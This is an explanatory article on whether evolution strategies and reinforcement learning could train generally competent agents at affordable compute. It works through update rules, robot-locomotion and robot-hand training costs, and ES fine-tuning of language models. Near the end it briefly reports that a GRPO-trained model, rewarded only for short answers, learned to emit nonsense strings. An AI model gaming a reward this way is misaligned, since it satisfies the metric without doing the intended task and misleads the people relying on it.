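# Could evolution strategies and reinforcement learning reach general competence with feasible computing power?

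## What is being asked, and how do the two methods learn?

Evolution strategies (ES) and reinforcement learning (RL) are two families of methods for training a neural network by trial and error. A neural network computes outputs from inputs using adjustable numbers called parameters, which run from thousands in a small network to billions or more in a large one. Here the network serves as a policy, which maps what an agent observes (such as the pixels of a game or the angles of a robot's joints) to its next action. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from start to final score. ES tests many slightly altered copies of the network and moves the parameters towards those of the copies that scored well. RL varies the network's actions and makes the actions that led to reward more likely.

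An engineer can use either method without knowing how to do the task, as long as they can score an attempt at it. This raises the question of how far trial and error could take a network that starts with random parameters. The ambitious target is general competence, meaning the ability to do, or quickly learn, most tasks that people can, without separate training for each. For an embodied agent, which senses and acts through a real or simulated body, those tasks include walking and handling objects. The usual assumption is end-to-end training, in which the network learns the whole path from raw observation to action and engineers build no intermediate stages, such as a module for recognising objects.

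The doubt is about how much computation the two methods would need. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures speed. A chip that sustains 10^15 FLOP/s performs a little under 10^20 FLOP in a day. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a run of 10^26 FLOP is about six orders of magnitude more than that chip performs in a day.

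### The argument from cost

The case against this route has four steps:

1. Training one bodily skill from scratch, such as walking in a simulator, takes a lot of computing.
2. General competence would take vastly more.
3. Hardware improves at a limited rate.
4. So the route is closed for a long time, unless algorithms improve greatly.

The first step is to measure how much computing power is needed. OpenAI's *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* (2017) describes a simulated humanoid that learned to walk in ten minutes on 1,440 processor cores. Uber recalled that early work of this kind ran on 720 to 3,000 processors, which seemed to put it out of reach for most researchers. Such figures become outdated, however, and Uber made the remark while releasing code that made the same research much faster and cheaper.

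Step 2 is an extrapolation, and most of the argument depends on it. Nobody has trained a generally competent agent from scratch, so nobody has measured how much computation it takes. Estimates have to rely on other evidence, often from biology. One estimate, about 10^41 FLOP, is the total computation that animal nervous systems have ever done. Researchers can measure the computation needed to learn to walk, but no known method converts that figure into an estimate for general competence.

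Step 3 combines a record of past hardware gains with a forecast that they will continue. Step 4 follows only if those gains cannot close the gap in step 2 within the period of interest. Its last clause allows an exception, but how much that exception covers depends on the same unknown gap. The argument is also about learning from scratch, so the first two steps do not directly describe a network that has already learned from human text.

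### Possible and affordable

One reading of the question is whether evolution strategies (ES) or reinforcement learning (RL) could reach general competence with unlimited computing power. Natural evolution is the main reason to think so, since variation and selection have produced general intelligence at least once. That supports trial and error in general more than ES in particular. OpenAI cautioned that, despite its name, ES has very little to do with biological evolution and is better thought of as a class of optimisation techniques. Ilya Sutskever, who worked on OpenAI's 2017 ES research, told MIT Technology Review that he believed ES would help towards artificial general intelligence, but he gave no estimate of the computing power needed.

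Or the question may mean "could anyone pay for it?", which is what the four steps are about. A current dispute over language models is also about affordability. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates that developers typically need 10,000 times more RL training compute to match the gain from using 100 times more compute when the model is run. He expects increases of that size to become impractical soon, which doesn't imply that RL stops working. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast and that the data on RL scaling are limited.

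What a developer can afford depends on two quantities:

$$\text{training compute} = \text{dollars spent} \times \text{FLOP per dollar}$$

A developer can get more computing through better hardware, which raises the FLOP per dollar, or through a larger budget. A company that rents ten times as many chips gets ten times the computing but pays ten times as much, and it can repeat this only until money, chips or electricity run short. Chips that do ten times the work for the same price give the same gain with no increase in spending. Better algorithms instead reduce the number of FLOP that the task requires.

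Spreading training across many cores can shorten it without making it much more efficient. The ten-minute humanoid run used 240 core-hours (1,440 cores for a sixth of an hour). OpenAI reports that A3C, a standard RL method, took about ten hours on 32 cores, or 320 core-hours. The humanoid run therefore took about a sixtieth of the time but used only about a quarter less computing, if the cores were comparable.

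### How evolution strategies learn

OpenAI describes ES as a problem where a million numbers go in (the parameters), one number comes out (the total reward), and the task is to find the best million numbers. ES uses no knowledge of what happens in between. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) scaled the method up for games and simulated robots, and *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applied a simplified version to language models. The simplified version works as follows, where θ is the full list of parameters.

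1. Draw N random perturbations, ε₁ to ε_N. Each is a list as long as θ, and each entry comes from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Build N variants of the network, θ + σε_i, where σ is a small number that sets how far the variants stray.
3. Run each variant and record its score, R_i.
4. Standardise the scores: subtract their mean and divide by their standard deviation, which gives Z_i.
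5. Update the parameters, with a step size α:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

Salimans and colleagues also divide by σ, a constant that Qiu and colleagues fold into α, and they use the ranks of the scores, whereas Qiu and colleagues use standardised scores. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) gives N = 30 and α = σ/2 as typical values in work on language models.

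In an invented example small enough to work by hand, a walker has two parameters, θ = (0.50, −0.30), and its score is the number of metres it walks before falling. The example uses σ = 0.1 and α = 0.05. The four scores average 10, and their deviations from the mean are 7, 1, −1 and −7. Dividing by N, as *ESSAM* (2026) does, gives a standard deviation of √(100/4) = 5.

| Perturbation ε | Variant tested | Metres walked | Z | Z × ε |
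|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.0, −0.5) | (0.60, −0.35) | 17 | 1.4 | (1.4, −0.7) |
| (0.5, 1.5) | (0.55, −0.15) | 11 | 0.2 | (0.1, 0.3) |
| (−1.0, 1.0) | (0.40, −0.20) | 9 | −0.2 | (0.2, −0.2) |
| (−0.5, −1.0) | (0.45, −0.40) | 3 | −1.4 | (0.7, 1.4) |

The last column sums to (2.4, 0.8). Dividing by four gives (0.6, 0.2), and multiplying by α gives a step of (0.03, 0.01). The new parameters are (0.53, −0.29).

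The best walker had a lower second parameter than the original, yet the update raises that parameter. This is because the worst walker had lowered it even further, and a bad result pushes the parameters away as strongly as an equally good one pulls them. ES therefore does not simply adopt the best variant's parameters. It also does not compare the variants with the network they came from, so the step would have been exactly the same if the unaltered walker had managed 20 metres, further than all four variants. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) found that this happens in practice, with long stretches of training in which nearly every variant scored worse than its parent while the parent kept improving.

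The rule works because it estimates a gradient, the direction in parameter space in which the score rises fastest. Raw scores are awkward for this, since a tiny change in a parameter can turn a stride into a fall and the score then jumps. Averaging over a Gaussian cloud of variants blurs the jumps into slopes. Writing F for the score, Salimans and colleagues give the slope of the blurred score as

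$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\left[F(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\right] = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[F(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon\right]$$

where E means the average over all possible perturbations. The right-hand side needs only scores and perturbations. ES replaces the full average with a sample of N.

### How a policy gradient learns

RL includes several kinds of algorithm. The closest relative of ES is the policy gradient, which is also the basis of most RL on language models. Here the network does not output a single action. It outputs a probability for each possible action, and the agent draws one at random. Training then repeats this cycle:

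1. Run the current policy for N episodes and record every observation, every action and the rewards.
2. For each action taken, use backpropagation (a procedure that works backwards through the network's arithmetic) to find how each parameter would have to change to make that action more likely.
3. Multiply that direction by the episode's score, usually after subtracting an average score.
4. Average over the episodes and take a small step.
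5. Collect new episodes with the changed policy.

In simplified symbols, the estimate of the gradient in the Stanford course notes *Policy Gradients* is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i\,\left(d_{i,1} + d_{i,2} + \dots + d_{i,T}\right)$$

Here R_i is the total reward of episode i, T is the number of steps in an episode, and d_{i,t} is the direction from step 2 of the cycle for the action taken at step t of episode i. This direction is the gradient of the log of the probability the policy gave that action. The update is θ ← θ + αĝ.

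Suppose another two-parameter walker chooses at each step between a long and a short stride. Each parameter is a preference for one of the strides, and the probability of a long stride is e^(θ_long) / (e^(θ_long) + e^(θ_short)). Both preferences start at 0, so each stride has probability one half. Calculus then gives (0.5, −0.5) as the direction that makes a long stride more likely and (−0.5, 0.5) as the direction that makes a short stride more likely. The walker runs four episodes of three strides each, with the same distances as before, standardised in the same way.

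| Strides taken | Summed direction | Metres walked | Z | Z × direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| long, long, short | (0.5, −0.5) | 17 | 1.4 | (0.7, −0.7) |
| long, short, short | (−0.5, 0.5) | 11 | 0.2 | (−0.1, 0.1) |
| long, long, long | (1.5, −1.5) | 9 | −0.2 | (−0.3, 0.3) |
| short, short, long | (−0.5, 0.5) | 3 | −1.4 | (0.7, −0.7) |

The sum is (1.0, −1.0) and the average is (0.25, −0.25). With α = 0.4, the preferences become (0.1, −0.1), and the probability of a long stride rises from 50% to about 55%.

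The table also shows the method's main weakness. In the 17-metre episode, the short stride gets the same credit as the two long ones, though it may have been a mistake that the walker survived. The 11-metre and 3-metre episodes used the same mix of strides, so the difference in distance came from their order or from luck. In a University of Michigan lecture, Johnson (2019) lists both problems among the differences between RL and ordinary training: outcomes may be random, and a reward may not depend directly on the action just taken.

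OpenAI's *Part 3*, a tutorial on policy optimisation, describes the standard fixes. The first is to weight each action only by the rewards that follow it, since an action cannot affect earlier rewards. Another is to subtract a baseline, typically the return that the agent could expect from that situation, which a second network learns to predict. The result, called the advantage, measures how much better the action turned out than the policy's usual choice. Subtracting an exact baseline leaves the average direction of the update unchanged and usually makes the update less erratic, so the agent needs fewer episodes to learn.

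### Noise in the parameters, noise in the actions

Both methods explore by adding randomness and keeping what helps. OpenAI called RL "guess and check" on actions and ES "guess and check" on parameters. A policy-gradient agent samples a random action at every step, while ES randomly changes the policy's parameters once, before the episode starts, and the changed policy can then act deterministically until the end.

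The source of noise in each method's estimate depends on when the method introduces randomness. In a policy gradient, the random terms add up over the episode. Salimans and colleagues show that for hard tasks, where no single action has much effect on the result, the variance of the estimate grows almost in proportion to the number of steps T. The matching term for ES does not depend on T, which favours ES for long episodes with delayed consequences. RL has remedies such as discounting, which gives less weight to distant rewards, but discounting biases the estimate when actions have lasting effects.

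The number of episodes ES needs depends instead on the number of parameters. Dailey and colleagues split an ES step into a useful part that points along the true gradient and a random part at right angles to it. In the simplest case, where the score is a linear function of the parameters, the useful part has expected length α and the random part about α√(d/N), for d parameters and N variants. With a million parameters and 100 variants, the random part is 100 times longer. Useful movement accumulates from step to step while random movement partly cancels, so the two totals become equal after about 10,000 steps. At 100 episodes per step, that is a million episodes, or one per parameter.

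That calculation is too pessimistic, because sideways movement does harm only if it makes behaviour worse. Salimans and colleagues argue that the difficulty of the problem matters more than the size of the network. For example, feeding every input twice to a simple linear model doubles the number of parameters without making the problem harder. Qiu and colleagues trained networks with billions of parameters using 30 variants, fewer than linear scaling would suggest they needed.

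The two kinds of noise also lead to different behaviours. Simulated humanoids trained with ES learned to walk sideways and backwards, gaits that Salimans and colleagues never saw with the RL method they used for comparison. But in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player must first fetch a key. An agent taking random actions occasionally gets it, while a randomly altered network almost never does. If no variant gets the key, they all score the same and ES has nothing to learn from.

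### Why both need so much experience

In supervised learning, the ordinary way to train a network to recognise images, every example comes with the right answer. Batra's Georgia Tech course *CS 7643* contrasts these desired outputs with the "evaluative feedback" of RL. If a picture is labelled "cat", that label is the output the network should have given, and backpropagation turns the error into an exact correction for every parameter. With only a score of 9 metres, a learner cannot tell which stride was wrong or what a better one would have been.

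OpenAI found that on MNIST, a standard set of labelled handwritten digits, estimating the gradient with ES was up to 1,000 times slower than computing it by backpropagation. ES becomes competitive only where no exact gradient is available and RL also has to estimate it from samples.

The experience also goes out of date. A labelled photograph remains just as useful however many times it is used for training, but the basic policy gradient is valid only for episodes that the current policy produced, and each update changes the policy. OpenAI's tutorial warns that further training on the same batch can, and usually does, wreck performance. ES also needs fresh trials after each update, because its old scores belong to variants of the previous parameters.

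Some writers measure the shortage in bits. An episode that ends in "pass" or "fail" conveys at most one bit, and only when the two results are equally likely. At a success rate of 1% the average is about 0.08 bits, so training from scratch on a hard task, where success starts near zero, supplies little information at first. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* calculates that a whole RL run with 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 attempts at each supplies at most 320,000 bits. Supervised training on text supplies information with every token (a word or piece of a word), so RL with episodes of thousands of tokens receives roughly 1,000 times less information per token. For long reasoning tasks, Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) puts the ratio closer to a million.

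These are upper limits on what a network could learn, as Ord notes. A network may fail to absorb much of the information in text, and one bit about success at the task may be more useful than many bits about the wording of a stranger's comment. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) is by a writer who at first accepted the argument but then could not reconcile it with RL's growing successes on language models. So the bit count explains why both methods need many episodes, but it is a poor guide to how many they need.

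Some tasks give more feedback than a pass or fail at the end. A simulated walker, for example, can earn a small reward at each step for the distance it covers. A policy gradient can credit each action with the rewards that came after it, while ES adds the rewards into one total per episode and ignores when each one came.

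## What does it cost to train one bodily skill from scratch?

A single 18-core machine can train a simulated humanoid to walk in about 11 hours. Salimans and colleagues did this, and also trained the humanoid in ten minutes on 1,440 cores. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) gives the single-machine time as 657 minutes. That is 197 core-hours, compared with 240 for the cluster, so the cluster finished sooner but used more computing in total.

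### How ES shares the work

An ES step consists mostly of independent episodes. If a step needs 1,440 episodes, 18 cores can run 80 each or 1,440 cores can run one each, and the total work is the same. With perfect sharing, 80 times as many cores would have cut the time 80-fold, but they cut it about 66-fold, which accounts for the extra 43 core-hours. Waiting is a likely cause, because an update cannot start until the longest episode ends, and episodes last far longer when the humanoid stays on its feet than when it falls at once. Salimans and colleagues therefore cap episode length. With a cap at twice the average length, the processors stay busy at least half the time.

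Sharing the work among machines is this effective only if they exchange little data. An ES worker (a core that runs its own episodes) sends one number, its score, while a worker in a parallel policy gradient has to send a whole gradient, with one number per parameter. The walking policy had two hidden layers of 64 units, which comes to about 29,000 parameters for the benchmark humanoid's 376 sensor readings and 17 motors.

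The other workers can reconstruct the rest because a starting number, the seed, determines a computer's whole sequence of random numbers. Every worker has the other workers' seeds in advance, so it can regenerate all the perturbations, weight each by its score, and compute the same update as the others without any worker sending parameters or perturbations.

Sharing the work among more cores has limits. Mania and colleagues mention a later version of ES that reached the same walking score in 3.7 minutes on 8,192 cores. That is about 505 core-hours, so if the cores were comparable, cutting the time from 10 minutes to 3.7 roughly doubled the total computing used.

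### A policy with no hidden layers

Mania and colleagues wanted to know how simple a method could be and still pass the benchmark. They kept the core of ES but replaced the neural network with a linear policy, in which each motor command is a weighted sum of the sensor readings. They also rescaled the readings to comparable ranges, without which the humanoid never learned to walk, and divided each step by the standard deviation of the scores.

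This method reached the same score as ES in a median time of 41 or 57 minutes on 18 cores, depending on the processor model. That is 12 or 17 core-hours, compared with 197 for ES on the same number of cores. The paper puts the saving at "at least 15 times" in one place and "up to 15 times" in another, but its timings on 18 cores give a factor between about 11 and 16. Part of the saving probably came from needing fewer simulator steps. To reach a set score on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, ES took about 32 million steps, a policy gradient method called TRPO took under 5 million, and the linear search took 2 million.

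In 2017, Salimans and colleagues called humanoid walking one of the most challenging control problems that RL could solve at the time. A year later, a single table of weights was enough to solve it, so the computing power they used depended at least as much on the method as on the skill. The first published estimate of the computing power needed to learn a skill is best read as an upper limit.

The scoring was also generous. The simulator awards 5 points for every time step on which the humanoid has not fallen, so standing still for a full episode of 1,000 steps earns nearly 5,000 of the 6,000 points that counted as success. Mania and colleagues had to remove this bonus during training, because otherwise their search settled on policies that stood still. (The best linear policies did move, and scored over 11,500, though some runs produced humanoids that hopped on one leg or walked backwards.)

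A single training time also doesn't show how widely runs vary. Mania and colleagues repeated the humanoid run with 100 random seeds. On 48 cores, a quarter of the runs finished within 13 minutes and another quarter took 45 minutes or more.

### The expensive cases were hands

Learning to handle objects took far more computing power than learning to walk. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) at OpenAI trained a policy to turn a block to requested orientations in the palm of the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a five-fingered robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom (independent ways to move). They simulated the hand on 384 machines with 16 cores each, a total of 6,144 cores. One more machine computed the updates on 8 graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do thousands of simple calculations at once. This system produced about two years of simulated experience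 per hour.

In a plain simulation, the policy learned the skill in about 3 simulated years, or 1.5 hours of real time. The full run took about 100 simulated years, or 50 hours of real time, and used some 307,000 core-hours, nearly 1,300 times as many as the ten-minute walking run.

The researchers used the additional 97 years to make the skill work outside the simulator. No simulation reproduces a real hand exactly, so they randomly varied friction, masses, joint damping and gravity between episodes, a technique called domain randomisation. A policy that works across all these variants is more likely to work on a real hand. On the physical hand, the policy trained with randomisation managed a median of 13 rotations in a row, compared with 0 for a policy trained without it. The policy trained with randomisation still did much worse than in simulation, where its median was 50, the maximum per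 trial.

For *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI used 920 machines with 32 CPU cores each, plus 64 GPUs, for several months. The policy trained on about 13,000 years of simulated experience. One month on those CPU cores is about 21 million core-hours.

The 13,000 years include a lot of development, because OpenAI kept changing the simulator, the algorithm and the network while training continued. It copied what earlier networks had learned into later ones, since a restart would have lost weeks or months of progress. A single run with the final settings might have needed less.

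The same project gives a cleaner figure for training a policy to turn a block. OpenAI trained the policy for 13.76 days at a quarter of its usual scale. If this means 100 of the usual 400 machines, the run took about a million core-hours. On the real hand, the policy managed a median of 11.5 successes in a row, slightly below the 2018 result. A policy that OpenAI trained for longer on more machines reached 42.

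So in 2018 and 2019, training a hand to perform a single manipulation skill did take days on thousands of cores, at least when the skill had to work on a real robot.

### Thousands of robots on one chip

All of these runs simulated the physics on ordinary processor cores, and this simulation probably took most of the computing time. The linear humanoid policy allows a rough check. Training took about 142,600 episodes of at most 1,000 steps, and computing an action takes about 13,000 FLOP, two for each of the 6,392 weights. Computing all the actions therefore took less than 2 × 10^12 FLOP, which a server core of the time could do in under a minute at its peak speed of roughly 5 × 10^10 FLOP/s. But training took 12 to 17 core-hours, and simulating the body must account for much of the difference.

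In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) moved the simulation onto the GPU, using Isaac Gym, a simulator from the chip maker NVIDIA. GPUs are fast at applying the same calculation to many sets of numbers, which is what simulating 4,096 copies of one robot requires. Moving the simulation also removed a slow data transfer. Earlier set-ups ran the simulation on processor cores and the learning on the GPU, and sending data between them can take up to 50 times as long as the GPU's own processing.

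On one GPU, Rudin and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in under 4 minutes, and over slopes, stairs and obstacles in under 20. They list earlier policies for rough ground that took between 12 and 120 hours to train. The longer run made 1,500 updates, each using 24 steps from each of 4,096 simulated robots, for a total of 147 million steps. At 50 steps per simulated second, that is 34 days of walking. The policy then climbed stairs on a physical robot, but errors in the robot's terrain map made it less reliable than in simulation, and the researchers had to reduce its top speed.

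Adding more robots eventually stops helping. If the amount of data per update is fixed, each added robot shortens the stretch of movement recorded from every robot, and Rudin and colleagues found that learning suffered when the stretches fell below about half a second. Using more data per update fixes this, but that data takes longer to collect.

Training hand skills also came to require less computing power. In the *Isaac Gym* (2021) experiments, a simulated Shadow Hand learned to rotate a cube in about 14 hours with 256 copies of the hand and in about 1 hour with 16,384 copies. It achieved ten successes in a row after five minutes. That result was only in simulation.

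*DeXtreme* (2022) trained a policy for a real robot hand on 8 GPUs, where OpenAI had used 400 servers and 32 GPUs for the comparable task. Some of that reduction may come from using a hand that was easier to control, with four fingers and a locked wrist. When Andrychowicz and colleagues locked the wrist of their own robot hand, the median number of successful rotations rose from 13 to 28.5.

### Using experience more than once

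PPO, the policy gradient method behind both the OpenAI hands and Rudin's walking robots, discards each batch after a few updates. Off-policy methods can keep old data because they train an additional network, the critic, to predict the future reward from taking a given action in a given situation. The critic can learn from records of past actions and what followed, whichever policy chose those actions. These methods then adjust the policy towards actions with a high predicted reward.

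*FastTD3* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, May 2025) combined an off-policy method with many parallel simulations and batches of 32,768 recorded steps. Thousands of simulations produce data so quickly that small batches would leave most of it unused, and Seo and colleagues suspect that a large, varied batch also gives the critic a steadier signal. The method solved a range of simulated humanoid tasks from the HumanoidBench collection in under 3 hours on one A100, a data-centre GPU. Strong earlier algorithms had failed many HumanoidBench tasks after 48 hours. HumanoidBench does not support GPU simulation, so the physics still ran on CPU cores, and the gain on those tasks must have come from other parts of the method.

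By December 2025, the time needed to train a humanoid robot to walk had fallen to 15 minutes on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained policies that control all the joints of two humanoid robots, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, and ran them on the physical machines. PPO learned more slowly on the same card and had trouble when the simulation pushed the robot every one to three seconds. The researchers used four data-centre GPUs to train policies for a harder task, copying recorded human movements, including a dance of over two minutes.

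Walking can now be trained in minutes on a single gaming computer, so the premise that a simple skill takes days on many machines is out of date in this case.

### The same skill in FLOP

A shorter run on fewer machines does not necessarily use less computation, so the table compares runs by multiplying processor time by the hardware's peak speed. It assumes 5 × 10^10 FLOP/s for a processor core, 4 × 10^13 for the RTX A6000 card in the 2021 walking run, and 8 × 10^13 for the RTX 4090. Real programs run well below peak speed, so every total is an upper bound.

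| Run | Skill | Processor time | FLOP at peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salimans and colleagues, 2017 | Simulated humanoid walks | 240 core-hours | 4 × 10^16 |
| Mania and colleagues, 2018 | Same task, linear policy | 12–17 core-hours | 2–3 × 10^15 |
| Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018 | Real hand turns a block | 307,000 core-hours (GPUs left out) | 6 × 10^19 |
| Rudin and colleagues, 2021 | Real four-legged robot climbs stairs | 20 minutes on one GPU | 5 × 10^16 |
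| Seo and colleagues, December 2025 | Real humanoid walks | 15 minutes on one GPU | 7 × 10^16 |

On these figures, the 2025 humanoid run used slightly more computation than the 2017 one. The comparison is rough, because the ratio would shift by a factor of ten if one program ran at 2% of peak speed and the other at 20%. Still, computation doesn't seem to have fallen nearly as much as the number of machines, since one RTX 4090 has about the same peak speed as the entire 1,440-core cluster. The main changes for walking were cheaper FLOPs and simulators that could use GPUs.

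The 2025 run also trained a much harder skill with a similar number of FLOP. The 2017 humanoid crossed flat ground in a simulation with fixed physics, and nobody tried the result on a robot. The 2025 robots had to follow commands for speed and direction, stand still when told to, cross rough ground, and cope with shoves, delayed actions and random changes in mass and friction.

On the other hand, the 2025 robots had more help. The 2017 benchmark rewarded moving forward and staying upright, with a small penalty for effort. Seo and colleagues also rewarded lifting the feet to a suitable height and penalised leaning, crossed feet, jerky commands and unusual poses. They raised the penalties gradually during training and used the robot's left-right symmetry to speed up learning. With this help, the robots had less to discover about walking through experience. The harder task and the extra help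 push the FLOP count in opposite directions, so we can't tell from these two runs how much the algorithms improved. The linear search is better evidence, since it beat ES by a factor of more than ten on the same task.

### What people build for each skill

At this level of computation per skill, it would be feasible to train a huge number of skills separately. A million skills at 7 × 10^16 FLOP each would take 7 × 10^22 FLOP. Even if each skill took as much computation as turning the block, a million would take about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, or around 70 days on 10,000 chips that each sustain 10^15 FLOP/s. If general competence were a list of separate skills, these figures would largely show that trial and error could reach it with feasible computing power.

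That sum leaves out the engineers' work. They had to build a reward and, almost always, a simulator for each of these skills, and would have to do so a million times for a million skills. A collection of single-skill policies is also no help with a task that none of them covers. Fast training runs for walking are only weak evidence about whether one agent can learn many tasks together.

Rewards are quite specific to the robot and the algorithm. The one that Rudin and colleagues wrote for four-legged robots had nine terms. When they applied the same set-up to Cassie, a two-legged robot, it did not walk until they added a reward for standing on one foot. In the *FastTD3* experiments, a reward that worked well with PPO gave the G1 robot such abrupt arm movements under FastTD3 that the gait was unusable on a real machine. Stronger penalties fixed this, but a robot trained with PPO on the corrected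 reward walked too slowly. The researchers concluded that the total score may not show whether a gait is usable, so somebody has to watch the robot and adjust the reward by hand.

Simulators need similar care. For the Rubik's cube, OpenAI modelled 26 pieces with a total of 66 degrees of freedom, and bevelled their edges by 1.4 millimetres because sharp edges left too little room for error. Small changes in the real world could also make a trained policy perform much worse. When OpenAI reran its 2018 block policy in 2019, the median fell from 13 successes to 2, presumably because the hand and its surroundings had changed.

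The skills did not extend far beyond the objects they were developed for either. Andrychowicz and colleagues took the policy they had trained on a block and trained it further on an eight-sided prism, which it rotated a median of 5 times on the real hand. With a ball, they never got more than a few rotations, perhaps because the simulation did not vary how objects roll.

Published training times also usually cover only the final run. Mania and colleagues argue that a count of experience should include every run used to choose settings such as the step size. Seo and colleagues describe a cycle in which engineers train a policy, try it on the robot, find a mismatch, correct the simulator and train again. A 15-minute run matters partly because it makes repeating this cycle practical, but the engineers still have to know what good walking looks like.

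A robot can also learn to walk without the simulator. In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) trained a real four-legged robot from random parameters in about 20 minutes, using a laptop's GPU, on surfaces that included grass and a hiking trail. Training took only about 20,000 steps of experience, some 7,000 times fewer than Rudin's run, although the robot was different and only had to walk forwards. (Smith and colleagues list Rudin's run at 14.7 million steps, but the batch size and number of updates in Rudin's paper give ten times that.) Their off-policy method makes many more updates per step, so it needs less experience but more computation for each step.

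The robot was rewarded only for moving forwards at about the target speed without turning. But the engineers also restricted each joint to a narrow range around a pose they had chosen, and found this restriction crucial. A separately learned policy put the robot back on its feet after a fall.

Real robots also cannot run faster than real time, and few laboratories own 4,096 of them to train in parallel. These limits are acceptable for a skill that takes 20,000 steps, but the policy that turned a block in the hand needed 100 years of practice.

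## Can evolution strategies train large networks?

Salimans and colleagues used ES to train a walking policy with about 29,000 parameters, but large language models have billions. The classic objection to ES is that random search is hopeless in so many dimensions.

### Why the noise grows with the network

In the simplest case, ES needs about one episode per parameter, because each episode gives only one score, which depends on all d parameters. If all parameters affect the score equally strongly, the correlation between any one parameter's perturbation and the score is 1/√d, or about 0.00003 for a billion parameters. Detecting a correlation that weak takes roughly d episodes.

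The same holds for the gradient as a whole. Write g for the true gradient, and assume that the score changes linearly with the parameters. A perturbation ε then changes the score in proportion to ε·g (each entry of ε times the matching entry of g, added up), and ES uses (ε·g)ε as its estimate of the gradient. This estimate is right on average, but its expected squared length is (d + 2)|g|², when it should be |g|². The difference, (d + 1)|g|², is the expected squared error of a single estimate. Averaging N independent estimates divides the error by N:

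$$\mathbb{E}\,|\hat g - g|^2 = \frac{d+1}{N}\,|g|^2$$

In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, an analysis of a recent variant of ES, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) prove that for a weight matrix with d entries, the error in the gradient estimate stays larger than the gradient itself until N reaches about d. Backpropagation computes the exact gradient on a batch of examples with about three times the arithmetic of running the network on them once. So with a billion parameters, ES would seem to need hundreds of millions of times more computation than backpropagation for even a rough estimate of the same gradient.

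### The reply from intrinsic dimension

In slides on their 2017 work, Salimans and colleagues, including Ilya Sutskever, stated the objection but reported that ES was still competitive with RL. Their explanation was that the speed of ES depends on the problem's intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in parameter space that affect the score.

The formula above shows why this could work. Suppose that only k directions affect the score. ES still adds noise in the other d − k directions, but that noise doesn't change the score. Within the k directions, the same calculation gives a squared error of (k + 1)/N times |g|². With k = 100, about 100 variants would give a rough estimate, whether the network had a thousand parameters or a billion. ES can do this without anyone identifying the k directions in advance.

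In a real network, the other directions are rarely perfectly flat, so random movement along them does some harm. Dailey and colleagues derive how much. If the scores are free of noise and the perturbations are small, the expected gain from one step of size α is about

$$\alpha\,|g| - \frac{\alpha^2}{2N}\,C$$

where C is the curvature of the score (how sharply it bends downwards as the parameters move) summed over all directions. The number of parameters does not appear in this formula. If every direction curved equally, C would grow in proportion to d, N would have to grow with it, and the objection would stand. But if a few thousand directions held nearly all the curvature, a small population (the number of variants, N) would be enough for a network of any size. You can't tell which case applies from the parameter count alone.

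The figures in the 2017 slides suggest that intrinsic dimension helps ES a lot but does not make it efficient. On Atari games, ES needed 3 to 10 times as much data as RL. In supervised learning, it was often 1,000 times slower than backpropagation. ES could solve MNIST overnight on a single GPU, which takes backpropagation minutes. CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, took days.

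### Thirty variants for billions of parameters

For years afterwards, researchers mostly applied ES to networks of a few million parameters or fewer. In 2025, Qiu and colleagues used it to fine-tune language models with up to 8 billion parameters, adjusting every parameter with a population of only 30. Fine-tuning is further training of a model already pretrained to predict large amounts of recorded human data, here mainly text.

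Their main task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They compared ES with PPO and with GRPO, an RL method that samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The table shows the percentage of problems solved. For GRPO, it shows the better result from two settings for each model.

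| Model | Before fine-tuning | PPO | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2 | 35.3 | 39.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

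Each method could attempt the same number of problems, and ES usually needed less than a fifth of that number to match the final RL scores. Qiu and colleagues used the same settings for every ES run but searched for good settings for each RL run.

They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give short answers, with a reward that depended only on length. When trained with GRPO, the model sometimes learned to output short strings of nonsense symbols unless the researchers penalised it for drifting from the original model. It did not do this when trained with ES, even without the penalty.

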